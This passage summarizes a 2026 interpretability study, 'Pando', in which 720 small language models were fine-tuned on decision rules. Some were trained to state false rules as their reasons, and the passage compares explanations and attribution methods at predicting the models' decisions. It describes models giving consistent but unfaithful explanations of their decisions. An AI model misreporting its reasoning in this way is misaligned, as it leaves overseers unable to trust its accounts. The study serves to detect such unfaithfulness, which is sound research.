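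Researchers can measure fidelity directly if they know the rule a model follows. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a language model with 2 billion parameters to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of data. Each copy learned a rule that depends on one to four of the fields. Some copies also learned to give the true rule as their reason, some learned to give a false rule that mentions none of the relevant fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

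The researchers kept only models that were right on more than 95% of validation cases. A model could therefore decide almost every case correctly and still explain its decisions with a rule it didn't use. Since it learned the false rule as thoroughly as the true one, its explanations could be very consistent. These models wrote their reason after the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often reasoning written before a decision is false.

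Zhong and colleagues then had a separate system predict each model's other decisions from ten examples. When the models' stated reasons were true, reading them worked at least as well as any method that examined the model's internals. When the reasons were false or absent, gradient-based attributions improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several more elaborate methods, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help.
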